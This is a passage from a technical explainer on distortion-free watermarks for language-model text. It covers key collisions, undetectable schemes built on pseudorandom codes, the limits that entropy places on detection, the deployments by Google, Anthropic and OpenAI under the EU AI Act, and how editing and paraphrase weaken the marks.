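Pairs helped every scheme in every setting, but under the restrictive settings even the best combination missed 72% of the marked texts. Pairs added little computation when few candidates remained. SynthID-Text even ran faster with them, taking 0.79 seconds per thousand tokens instead of 0.86, because the 30-layer calculation ran half as often. Pairs would require more computation with settings that leave many candidates.

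Pairs also create a weakness, since inserting or deleting a single word shifts the boundaries of every pair after it. To find the boundaries again, Chen and colleagues use a second detector that can skip tokens at a small penalty. After GPT-5 Mini rephrased 30% of each passage, this detector recognized 72.3% of texts with paired SynthID-Text at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with 59.0% for the single-token version. They did not test pairs with the Gumbel-max rule, so it is unclear whether the method would improve on TextSeal.

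### QuantileMark: hiding a message

*QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) adapts inverse transform sampling to carry a message, such as a user identifier. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into four equal bins, each representing two bits, and draws u only from the bin that matches the next part of the message. In the soup example, with "hot" first and "thin" last, a u below 0.5 always produces "hot" and a u between 0.5 and 0.75 always produces "salty". A u above 0.75 produces "salty" a fifth of the time and "thin" otherwise. Averaged over the four bins, the probabilities are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

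This average assumes that all messages are equally likely, but a customer with a fixed identifier always sends the same one. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the key to shuffle the assignment of messages to bins at each step. If every bin is equally likely for any given message, the average over keys is correct for each customer separately.

The detector must run the original model to reconstruct the intervals. With 24 bits hidden in 300 tokens, QuantileMark recovered 98.9% of the bits when Llama-2-7B continued web text and 95.0% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered questions. A multi-bit version of the red-green method recovered 97.0% and 87.7%, and it raised perplexity on the web text from 7.68 to 10.35. Perplexity with QuantileMark was 7.40, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference from the unmarked 7.68 to chance.

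## Keeping the promise over whole answers and repeated prompts

Gumbel-max, tournament sampling and the reweighting rules all preserve the probability of a single token if that token gets fresh random numbers. But most watermarks compute those numbers from a fixed key and the last few tokens, so the numbers repeat whenever the same tokens recur.

Suppose a restaurant review uses the phrase "The soup was" twice, and each time the next word is "hot" with probability 0.5, "salty" with 0.3 and "thin" with 0.2. In ordinary sampling, the two words match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. They always match under a Gumbel-max watermark whose random numbers are determined by the key and the last three tokens. Averaged over keys, this watermark preserves each word's probabilities but changes the distribution of whole reviews.

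### Four levels of guarantee

The weakest guarantee, single-token non-distortion, requires the sampling rule to preserve each token's probability at a single step, averaged over that step's random value. This constrains only the rule, so a watermark can meet it even if it uses the same random value repeatedly.

A stronger guarantee covers a whole answer. Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives the answer y to a prompt, and Q_k(y) the probability under the watermark with key k. The watermark preserves the distribution of the answer if

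average over k of Q_k(y) = P(y)

for every prompt and every y. In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues call such a watermark weakly distortion-free. They call it strongly distortion-free if it also preserves the joint distribution of any number of answers. When one key serves all n answers, this means

average over k of Q_k(y₁) × … × Q_k(yₙ) = P(y₁) × … × P(yₙ)

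Undetectability replaces the exact equation with a test. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, consider any program D whose running time grows at most polynomially with the key length λ. D can query the original model and a second model, which is either the original again or a watermarked version with a randomly drawn key. It can choose each prompt in light of the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if, for every such D,

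|Pr[D outputs 1 with the original] − Pr[D outputs 1 with the watermark]| ≤ negl(λ)

where negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other inverse polynomial as the key gets longer.

| Guarantee | What the average covers | What a user sees while the provider keeps one key |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The random value for one step | A repeated phrase may always continue the same way, even within an answer |
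| One answer | The key, drawn anew for each answer | One answer looks ordinary, but a second may copy it |
| Many answers | The key, drawn once for all answers | Any number of answers looks ordinary, even to a test with unlimited time |
| Undetectability | The key, drawn once for all answers | Answers look ordinary to every efficient test |

The word "distortion-free" can refer to different rows of this table. Sander and colleagues use it for the one-token guarantee. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) uses it for a watermark that an efficient adversary cannot recognize from a single answer. Under that paper's definitions, every undetectable watermark is also distortion-free, but someone who collects several answers can detect many distortion-free watermarks.

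Undetectability depends on the adversary having limited computing power. Christ and colleagues prove that someone with unlimited time can expose any useful watermark by collecting answers from the watermarked and original models and running the detector on them with every possible key. Under the right key, the detector flags far more of the watermarked answers than of the others. With a 128-bit key and a detector that recognizes nearly every marked answer, 2,560 answers are enough by their formula, but trying all 2¹²⁸ keys is far beyond any computer.

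### What goes wrong when a key repeats

Under Gumbel-max with a fixed key, regenerating from the same prompt returns the same answer. If the answer is a single word about the soup, "hot" comes up twice with probability 0.5 instead of 0.25, and "hot" followed by "salty" never occurs, although it should have probability 0.15. The total variation distance between the distributions of pairs under the fixed key and under independent sampling is 0.62. For long answers it approaches 1, because two independently sampled long answers almost never match. A user can notice the repetition just by asking for another answer. Sander and colleagues warn that a repeated context can also lock the model into a loop within a single answer.

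Wu, Chen and colleagues call the reuse of random values a key collision and argue that a provider with one secret key cannot avoid it forever. If the software hashes the last n tokens, the number of distinct values is at most the vocabulary size to the power n. If it numbers the positions in an answer, the number of distinct values is the length of the longest answer, typically 10,000 to a million tokens.

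They prove that under key collisions, a watermark is strongly distortion-free only if every key leaves the token probabilities exactly as they were, in which case there is nothing to detect. A short calculation explains why. Let q be a token's probability under a randomly drawn key, so that its average is the model's probability p. Two draws under the same key both give that token with probability

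average of q² = p² + variance of q

whereas independent draws would both give it with probability p². If q differs between keys at all, the token repeats too often. In the earlier weather example, the probability of "damp" had a variance of 0.01 across the two keys, which is exactly what raised the chance of a repeat from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100.

How much q varies depends on the sampling rule. Wu, Chen and colleagues show that for Gumbel-max and inverse transform sampling, a single key's distribution is on average 1 − Σp² away from the model's. The figures below are for each rule applied to the soup example.

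| Sampling rule | Average distance of one key's distribution | Chance that two draws under one key match |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0 | 0.38 |
| One tournament layer | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| γ-reweight | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Gumbel-max or inverse transform | 0.62 | 1 |

More tournament layers would raise both figures for tournament sampling.

One possible remedy is to use a different secret key for each answer. The detector must then try all the keys, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If a single key has a false positive rate of p, M keys have a rate of 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p = 0.001 and a thousand keys, the detector would flag 63% of unwatermarked texts. The provider can compensate with a stricter threshold. For a 100-token text under Gumbel-max, raising the threshold from a score of about 134 to 155 brings the overall rate back to roughly 1 in 1,000. A thousand keys may therefore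 be practical, but the detector's computation grows in proportion to the number of keys, so using a new key for each of a billion answers is impractical.

### The repeated-prompt experiment and the beta-watermark

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested their theory on text summarization and machine translation. When they generated one answer per prompt, the distortion-free schemes showed no significant change in quality. They then drew 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and measured the gap between each prompt's average scores with and without the watermark. They used the chance difference between two unwatermarked runs as a baseline. For translation, they scored answers with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The baseline gap was 0.77 points, compared with 5.64 for Gumbel-max and 5.54 for inverse transform sampling. Red and green lists with δ =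 2, which do distort each answer, had a smaller gap of 3.78.

The gap counts differences in either direction, so these figures do not mean that Gumbel-max produces worse translations. When it repeats one translation 100 times, the average score is that translation's score, good or bad, whereas the scores of 100 different translations average out. A user who receives a poor answer therefore can't get a better one by asking again.

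To reduce the problem, Wu, Chen and colleagues propose the beta-watermark. γ-reweight discards the first half of the shuffled line of probabilities, but the beta-watermark gives that half a total probability of β and the second half 1 − β, with β between 0 and 0.5. At β = 0 this is γ-reweight, and at β = 0.5 the watermark disappears. For a given key, this is equivalent to applying γ-reweight with probability 1 − 2β and sampling normally otherwise, so β = 0.2 switches the watermark off for a random 40% of tokens. In the soup example, setting β to 0.2 lowers the distance from 0.43 to 0.26 and the chance of a match from 0.68 to 0.49.

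The beta-watermark becomes harder to detect as β rises. The translation gaps below come from the repeated-prompt test, and the detection rates come from about 2,000 watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

| β | Translation gap (baseline 0.77) | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | 94.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 89.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 71.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 40.7% |

γ-reweight alone accounts for most of the improvement over Gumbel-max, reducing the gap from 5.64 to 1.24. Raising β to 0.3 removes most of the remaining gap, but the detector then misses more than half of the marked texts.

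The impossibility theorem applies only when keys collide, and Wu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it might not cover a method with an unlimited supply of keys. They list the scheme of Christ and colleagues among those that fail, but describe it as taking its random numbers from the token's position alone. That description matches an intermediate version in Christ and colleagues' 2023 paper, which can safely mark only one answer. The finished scheme also uses the text of the answer, which makes collisions extremely unlikely.

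### Longer lists, masking and mixed keys

Kuditipudi and colleagues start each answer at a random place in a list of random numbers, which makes collisions rarer but does not prevent them. If the list has 256 positions, a prompt has at most 256 different answers under that list. By the birthday calculation, a user has about an even chance of seeing an exact repeat after 20 answers. An answer longer than the list also reuses numbers unless the software switches the watermark off when the list runs out. A longer list postpones both problems but slows detection. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn note that this trade-off has no complete solution. If the list is short enough for an efficient detector to search, some efficient test can also detect the watermark without the key.

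Wang and Shang's scheme, WEPA, adds variety without a longer list. At each step, the software moves forward by a random number of places between 1 and d. With d = 1, it follows the list in order, as Kuditipudi and colleagues do. With d = 2 and a list of 256, a 20-token answer can follow roughly 268 million paths. Wang and Shang also align the text with the list faster. Testing a 256-token text took 8.2 seconds with d = 2, compared with 34 minutes for their optimized version of the earlier detector and almost 14 hours for the original. The long times are partly due to comparing each text with 10,000 randomly drawn keys. The watermark was slightly harder to detect with d = 2 than with d = 1. The extra variety does not make WEPA undetectable, and Wang and Shang prove undetectability only for a separate theoretical construction.

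Repeated-context masking keeps the distribution of a single answer unchanged. The software records every context (the last few tokens) that it has used in the current answer. It applies the watermark the first time a context appears and samples normally after that. In the restaurant review, the second "The soup was" would be followed by a freshly drawn word, and the two words would match 38% of the time, as they should. The unmarked tokens provide no evidence of the watermark, so it is harder to detect in repetitive text.

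If the software clears its record of contexts after each answer, a second request can still return a copy of the first answer. Keeping the record across answers would protect the answers jointly, but the provider would have to store every context, and common phrases would soon lose their watermark permanently. Sander and colleagues left masking off in their main tests of TextSeal because contexts of three or more tokens seldom repeat. The watermark in those tests therefore guarantees an unchanged distribution for each token but not, strictly, for each answer.

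TextSeal's two keys make identical answers less likely. They also let each context appear twice before masking becomes necessary, because the software can use the other key the second time. By default, TextSeal uses one key 90% of the time and the other 10%, so two answers use the same key at a given step 82% of the time. If every token were as uncertain as the one in the soup example, two answers would agree at each step with probability 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.38 = 0.89, and about 9% of pairs would still be identical after 20 tokens. For a given pair of keys, each context has at most two possible next tokens. A user who asked about the soup a thousand times might get "salty" about 900 times, "hot" about 100 times and "thin" never.

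Another way to add variety is to skip the watermark for some tokens, but the rule for choosing them can change the probabilities. For example, a designer might discard a Gumbel-max choice and redraw it normally whenever the winning random number is below a threshold τ, since a low number provides little evidence of the watermark. Likely tokens often win with low numbers, so this rule redraws them more often. Sander and colleagues calculate that with τ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.858 and 0.142. They correct this by using the threshold τ^p, where p is the winning token's probability. Every token then has the same chance τ of being redrawn, so the average output distribution again matches the model's exactly.

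### A watermark that takes its seed from its own text

Christ and colleagues give every answer its own seed, a value from which the software computes the random numbers, without storing it. In the simple version they describe first, the software generates a whole answer, computes a keyed hash of it and discards the answer unless the hash consists of b zeros. As long as no answer comes up twice, the hash behaves like a fresh random number unrelated to the content, so the surviving answers have the original distribution. With b = 10, the false positive rate is 1 in 1,024, but the model must produce 1,025 answers on average for each one it delivers.

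The efficient version marks an answer while generating it. It first writes each token as a string of binary digits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and then draws the digits one at a time:

1. The software draws each digit normally. If the chosen digit had probability p, it adds −log₂ p to a running total, called the empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ bits, the software saves the answer so far as the seed.
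3. For every later digit, it computes a pseudorandom number u from the key, the seed and the digit's position. The digit is 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1, and 0 otherwise.

The opening is ordinary text because the software has not used the key yet. The rest has the right distribution as long as the seed is new. After t − 1 earlier answers, the probability that the next answer repeats one of their seeds is at most (t − 1) × 2^−λ. With λ = 128 and a billion earlier answers, this is about 3 in 10³⁰. Repeating a prompt does not help an adversary, because a prompt with only one likely answer never produces enough entropy to activate the watermark.

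At one bit of entropy per token, a 128-bit seed takes up the first 128 tokens, so a 100-token answer has no watermark and a 500-token answer has one only in its last 372 tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, the seed takes up the first 1,280 tokens.

The detector is not told where the seed ends, so it tries every opening of the text and scores what follows. The published threshold is λ standard deviations above the average score of unmarked text, which is convenient for a proof but extremely strict in practice. At one bit per token and 17 digits per token, the average score of marked text would not reach this threshold until about 580,000 tokens after the seed. A threshold of six standard deviations would reduce that to about 1,300 tokens. A practical detector would therefore need a threshold chosen separately from the length of the seed.

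Christ and colleagues also describe a version that can detect the watermark in an excerpt. It repeatedly replaces the seed with the block of marked text it has just produced, so two complete consecutive blocks are enough for detection. Both versions are fragile because changing one word of a seed changes every random number that depends on it. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) notes that the scheme lacked experimental validation and cites evidence that slow generation would make it hard to use in practice.

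Any undetectable scheme must leave predictable answers unmarked. If a scheme marks answers with only t bits of empirical entropy, those answers are common enough for an adversary to detect the change by measuring their frequencies, using a number of queries exponential in t. High average entropy doesn't guarantee that most answers can be marked. Suppose a model gives the same reply 99% of the time and otherwise outputs 10,000 random bits. Its average entropy is over 100 bits, but an undetectable watermark can mark only about 1% of its answers.

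### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn address the fragility with pseudorandom error-correcting codes. An ordinary error-correcting code adds structure to a message so a receiver can recover it after some bits have changed. A pseudorandom code hides this structure, so its codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. It has three algorithms: Gen creates a key, Encode produces a new codeword each time, and Decode recognizes a damaged codeword. To mark text, the software uses a fresh codeword in place of the random bits it would have used for sampling.

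A pseudorandom code gives each answer a different codeword, and the detector checks for the structure that all codewords share. A single fixed string of random bits would also survive editing, because a detector could compare any text with it. But it would bias the first token of every answer toward the string's first bit, the second token toward the second bit, and so on.

The text must reflect the codeword without changing the model's probabilities. If the next binary token should be 1 with probability 0.3, one rule is to output 1 with probability 0.6 when the codeword bit is 1, and always output 0 when the bit is 0. Codeword bits look like fair coin flips, so the token is still 1 with probability 0.3. It matches the codeword bit 80% of the time, so the detector can treat the text as a damaged copy of the codeword. If the probability of a 1 is only 0.01, the token matches 51% of the time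 and provides almost no evidence.

Christ and Gunn's codes use many small groups of positions, known only to the key holder. The original codeword has an even number of 1s in each group, and the encoder then flips some bits at random to hide the pattern. The detector counts how many groups in the text have an even number of 1s. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of three, and each bit of the text matches the original codeword with probability 0.8, including the effect of the encoder's flips. About 608 groups will be even, compared with 500 in unmarked text, a difference of nearly seven standard deviations. If an editor then flips 10% of the bits at random, about 555 groups will be even, which is still 3.5 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

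Larger groups hide the structure better but tolerate fewer errors. A 2,000-bit code has about 1.3 billion possible groups of three, few enough for a computer to search, but about 3 × 10²⁶ possible groups of ten. With groups of ten and the same 80% match, however, only about 503 of 1,000 would be even. A difference of five standard deviations from chance would take roughly 680,000 groups and a correspondingly long text.

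### The assumptions behind the codes

The 2023 scheme assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and they underlie most of cryptography. Christ and Gunn rely on more specific assumptions, including the hardness of learning parity with noise (LPN). Each LPN sample consists of a random set of positions in a secret string of bits and a report of whether the string has an odd or even number of 1s at those positions. Some of the reports are wrong at random. The assumption is that no efficient program can distinguish the reports from coin flips.

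Christ and Gunn prove their codes pseudorandom under either of two assumptions. The first, usually called subexponential hardness, is that LPN resists even attacks whose running time grows like 2 to a multiple of √n, where n is the size of the problem. The second requires only that LPN resist polynomial-time attacks, but adds the planted XOR assumption, that no efficient program can find a small hidden group of rows that cancel out in an otherwise random table of bits.

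The resulting watermark was the first undetectable one to tolerate a constant rate of errors. It survives cropping, random substitution of any fixed fraction of the bits below one half, and random deletion of any fixed fraction below one. The deletion result also assumes that mismatches between the text and the codeword behave like independent random flips, which Wang and Shang call "clearly unrealistic" for language models. Random errors are also easier to withstand than deliberate edits, since a person who wants to remove a watermark can choose which words to change.

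Researchers are still studying the security of the codes. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) examines a language-model version in which the number of hidden groups is 99% of the code's length. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) still cites subexponential LPN as a basis for pseudorandom codes.

### Constructions from 2025 and 2026

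*Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) reduces the entropy that a robust watermark needs. Christ and Gunn's method works on binary tokens, and for a real vocabulary it needs many tokens whose entropy is comparable to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Text from language models rarely comes close. A 2024 code by Golowich and Moitra tolerates deliberate edits to almost all tokens, but it also needs high entropy and a vocabulary that grows with the security level. Mazor and colleagues require only that a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough passage have one bit of empirical entropy each, whatever the vocabulary size.

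Their watermark withstands random replacement of any fixed share of tokens below one half, under the same LPN assumption that Christ and Gunn use. The replacements can be synonyms, which is closer to real editing than flipping binary digits. Their paper also explains why no scheme could guarantee as much against deliberate edits when each token has one bit of entropy. If a text consists of fair coin flips, an editor who can change half of them can reach at least half of all possible texts. Either some of those texts escape detection, or the detector flags at least half of all random texts.

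*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) aims to protect against a more capable editor, who chooses the edits deliberately and knows the secret key but can make only a small number of them. Mazor and colleagues combine a code of this kind with their own method to mark low-entropy text. If a fraction δ of the tokens have one bit of entropy, the tolerable share of edits is roughly proportional to δ⁴, so halving δ reduces it about sixteenfold. The proof also relies on a newer "permuted codes" assumption, which Mazor and colleagues call non-standard.

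A watermark can be undetectable and resistant to editing but still be forgeable. According to *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026), only a few undetectable schemes also prevent forgery, by hiding a digital signature in the text. Wang and Shang judged in 2025 that no existing undetectable scheme was practical. Their own undetectable scheme assumes that a sparse form of LPN is hard. It is also theoretical, and their experiments tested only WEPA.

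## What a distortion-free watermark gives up

Commercial text watermarks use the simpler token-by-token rules rather than the undetectable schemes. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, as Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) notes. Anthropic began marking Claude's text in August 2026, and OpenAI followed in October with textGrain. The published methods behind all three can leave each token's probability unchanged on average over keys, but that guarantee limits how much evidence of the watermark the text can carry.

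### Why providers mark text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to ensure that machines can detect their output as artificial. The rule took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*. AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026) reports that existing systems have until the end of the year to comply. About 190 organizations, including Anthropic, signed a Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content that explains how to comply. The first draft of the code asked signatories to combine several marking techniques, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026).

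According to Adobe Experience League's *The AI Watermark Paradox*, the Act doesn't prescribe a marking method and applies only as far as marking is technically feasible. Signed metadata works for image files, but text loses its metadata when someone copies it out of a chat window, whereas a pattern in the words is copied with them. The Act's marking duty doesn't cover text quality, so a watermark that distorts the text would presumably satisfy it too, and providers choose for themselves whether to avoid distortion.

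Anthropic and OpenAI have interpreted the same duty quite differently. The table draws on Anthropic's help page and Rijo's (2026) account of OpenAI's plans, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Worldwide | European Union for ChatGPT and Codex |
| Models | All those launched since August 2, 2026, and several older ones | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output, with the criteria unpublished |
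| Developers using the API | Marked on supported models, but not reliably on several older ones if the developer changes the sampling settings | Unmarked unless the developer opts in, on select models |
| Who may use the detector | Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educators and EU civil society groups, plus some companies checking their own output | Approved researchers and expert organizations, case by case |

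Anthropic watermarks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Customers cannot turn it off, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*. The watermark meets Anthropic's duty as a provider, but a business that publishes Claude's text may have its own labeling duties, for example on matters of public interest. OpenAI started more narrowly, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

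### Evidence cannot exceed entropy

*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a distortion-free watermark cannot provide more evidence per token than the entropy the key removes. The paper measures evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the detector's observations are in marked text than in unmarked text.

The detector observes a token x and the key's random value k. In unmarked text the two are unrelated, so x has its ordinary probability P(x) whatever the key. In marked text it has probability Q_k(x). Because Q_k averages to P, the evidence works out as

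average of log₂ (Q_k(x) / P(x)) = entropy of P − average entropy of Q_k

The right side is the entropy that the key removes. It cannot exceed the entropy of P, and it equals that entropy under Gumbel-max, where the key fully determines the outcome. In the soup example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy of P is 1.49 bits.

This gives a minimum for any detector. To catch 80% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, a detector needs at least

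0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.01) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.99) = 4.6 bits

of evidence from the whole text. Four tokens as uncertain as the one in the soup example could supply that in principle, although practical detectors need more. A 200-token passage with 0.02 bits per token contains only 4 bits, so no distortion-free watermark could reach that detection rate, however clever its detector.

In Anthropic's example, the next word in a sentence about Isaac Newton's "Principia" has to be "Mathematica", so there is no choice of word to carry the watermark. Code that must be exact also carries little of the watermark, though comments allow more choice of wording. When Claude corrects only the grammar of someone's essay, the evidence comes from a handful of corrections, which may be too few for the watermark to be detected.

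Anthropic describes the watermark as using low-stakes choices, but the published SynthID-Text method works from probabilities and doesn't measure the stakes. The watermark can therefore affect facts as well as style. If a model gives similar probabilities to two dates for a battle, the key helps select one, just as it helps select between "grey" and "overcast". Averaged over keys, the wrong date is no more likely than it would be without the watermark, so this doesn't reduce quality.

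Watermarks are much harder to detect in code and mathematics than in everyday answers. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, Sander and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in 89% of 200-token answers to everyday questions, but in only 50% of programming answers at 256 tokens. For their own TextSeal2, the rates were 91% and 55%. On competition mathematics, they detected TextSeal2 in only 41% of answers even at 2,048 tokens, and it did better than every other watermark in that test. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) also single out coding as especially hard to watermark in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*.

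### textGrain and its entropy budget

Under a fixed key, each bit of evidence costs one bit of variety, because both come from the same entropy. Gumbel-max spends all of it and gives the same answer every time. OpenAI's textGrain lets the designer set a budget β, the largest share of each token's entropy that the key may remove. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the procedure:

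1. The software uses the key to sort the vocabulary into blocks and adds up the probability of each block.
2. It sets up a table with one row per block and several equally likely columns, and gives every cell a random number derived from the key.
3. It spreads each block's probability across the columns, favoring cells with high numbers as far as the budget allows.
4. It selects a column with the key, then draws a block and a token at random from the probabilities in that column.

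Suppose "hot" forms one block and "salty" and "thin" form the other, so each block has probability 0.5. With two columns, step 3 might split the 0.5 for "hot" into 0.4 in the first column and 0.1 in the second, and split the other block's 0.5 into 0.1 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

| Token | First column | Second column | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| salty | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
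| thin | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The key removes 0.28 of the 1.49 bits here, or 19%. The rest remains random, so a user who asks again can get a different word with the same key.

In OpenAI's tests on psychology passages, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages, Rijo reports. The detector was set to a false positive rate of 1%. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, as the entropy limit predicts. OpenAI also stated that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. In one of their tests, Sander and colleagues detected textGrain and SynthID-Text at the same rate, 89% for 200-token answers. They wrote their own version of textGrain because OpenAI had not released its code, and OpenAI's settings may differ.

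### Editing removes the mark

Most of these watermarks compute the random numbers for each token from the few tokens before it, so changing one token also destroys the evidence from the next few. Suppose a scheme uses the last three tokens and someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random. A token then provides evidence only if it and the three before it are all unchanged, which has probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32.

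Before the edits, a passage that scored 3.2 standard deviations above unmarked text would have had an 80% chance of detection at a 1% false positive rate. After the edits, it would score only about 1.0 standard deviation above and have about a 9% chance of detection. This is a rough calculation for a generic scheme, but OpenAI's result is similar. According to Rijo, detection of textGrain fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed.

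When Sander and colleagues had a language model paraphrase watermarked text, nearly every watermark they tested disappeared, including their own. Aaronson acknowledges in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that a little extra work can remove the kind of watermark he proposed and Anthropic now uses. A distortion-free watermark can therefore identify text that people pass on mostly unchanged, but it offers little protection against someone determined to hide the text's origin.

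Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain tolerates less editing than Gumbel-max. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) still carries the watermark after editing. The chance that a token is anything but the likeliest choice is about n^(−q). As n grows, detection is possible under these conditions:

- textGrain with a fixed number of columns: p + q < 1/2
- Gumbel-max: 2p + q < 1

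If a text has 10,000 tokens and each has a 10% chance of differing from the most likely choice, q is 1/4. Ignoring constant factors, about 10% of the marked tokens must then survive for textGrain to remain detectable, compared with 3% for Gumbel-max. The theorem describes very long texts, so it doesn't give a detection rate for a short essay.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace textGrain's weakness to its limited number of columns rather than to the randomness it preserves. They construct a simple alternative that removes the same amount of entropy and stays detectable in cases where textGrain does not. Adding columns as the text grows would help textGrain, but only with a better detector than the one in OpenAI's report, which adds up a score for each token.

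### What a detected mark proves

A detector tests whether the words match the key. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from someone else's text that Claude heavily edited. If a person writes an article in French and asks Claude for an English version, the result carries a full watermark, because Claude chose every English word. An article that Claude merely proofread may carry no detectable mark. The strength of the evidence depends on how many words the model chose, which can be a poor guide to whose ideas the text expresses.

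A missing mark proves even less, because the passage may be too short, someone may have edited it, or it may come from an older model. Another company's model would use a different key and perhaps a different method, so each provider's detector recognizes only that provider's text. Leaving the output distribution unchanged also does nothing to stop someone from forging the mark.

The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common marked text is. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays with a detector that catches 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 essays are marked, the detector flags 80 of them and 9 unmarked ones, so about a tenth of the flags are wrong. If only 10 are marked, it flags 8 of them and about 10 unmarked ones, so more than half of the flags are wrong.

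OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user or reveal the conversation. OpenAI said it kept the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives." An unrestricted detector would also let people check whether they had succeeded in removing a watermark. Most people cannot check for Claude's watermark either, as Stellman (2026) observes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

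TextSeal2 partly gets around this restriction. It converts the random numbers from two keys into normally distributed values, combines them, mixes in fresh noise and applies the Gumbel-max rule. The provider can publish one key and keep the other secret, which lets anyone run a weaker test. In one setting, this test recognized 27% of 100-token answers and 67% of 200-token answers.

Combining the keys also improves the full test. The original TextSeal uses only one key per token, so averaging both keys' scores dilutes the evidence. TextSeal2 uses both keys for every token, and its detector scores the same combination that influenced the choice of token. At equal variety, its detection rate on 100-token answers was 8 to 22 percentage points higher than TextSeal's, depending on the model.

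### What distortion can buy

A watermark that changes the average probabilities has a second source of evidence. If Q is the average distribution with the watermark, the evidence per token becomes

(entropy of Q − average entropy of Q_k) + divergence of Q from P

The last term is zero for a distortion-free scheme. Distortion can also increase the first term, because it may make the output more uncertain than it would be under the model's original distribution.

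The table uses the earlier example of red and green lists, where each token is chosen from two candidates with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, one green and the other red. The bonus added to the green candidate's score is δ. The last column shows the fewest tokens chosen this way that could allow 80% detection at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Watermark | Average probability of the unlikely token | Most evidence per token | Fewest tokens |
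|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion-free limit | 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 57 |
| Red and green lists, δ = 2 | 0.035 | 0.060 bits | 77 |
| Red and green lists, δ = 5 | 0.30 | 1.52 bits | 4 |

With δ = 2, the watermark distorts the text and still provides less evidence than a distortion-free scheme could. Only the extreme setting gives a large advantage, and it produces the unlikely token 30% of the time. No provider could accept that in a program, where the unlikely token may well be a bug.

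These figures are upper limits, and a detector that doesn't know the model's probabilities will get less evidence from the same text. Still, they show that accepting distortion doesn't necessarily make a watermark easier to detect. A watermark in predictable text remains hard to detect unless the designer makes the text noticeably less predictable.

### The conflict with speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them in a single pass. Let q be the small model's probability for a token and p the large model's. The software always keeps a drafted token if p is at least q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. When it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave less probability than the large model did.

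| Token | Draft probability q | Large model's p | Chance of keeping a draft | Chance as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| salty | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| thin | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The software keeps 80% of drafts, and the final probabilities exactly match the large model's. For example, "salty" appears as a draft with probability 0.2 and as a replacement with probability 0.2 × 0.5, for a total of 0.3. In general, the share of drafts kept is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' distributions.

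A watermark complicates this procedure. Hu and Huang (2024) described the conflict as an inevitable trade-off, and Sander and colleagues credit Hu and Huang's paper with two ways of handling it. One is to watermark both models with the same key and compare the watermarked distributions. This marks the whole text, but the software keeps fewer drafts. The distance between two averages cannot exceed the average distance, so the watermarked distributions are, on average over keys, at least as far apart as the original ones. With Gumbel-max in the soup example, the share of drafts kept falls from 80% to 79.4%. The loss is larger when the models or the watermark make the two choices differ more.

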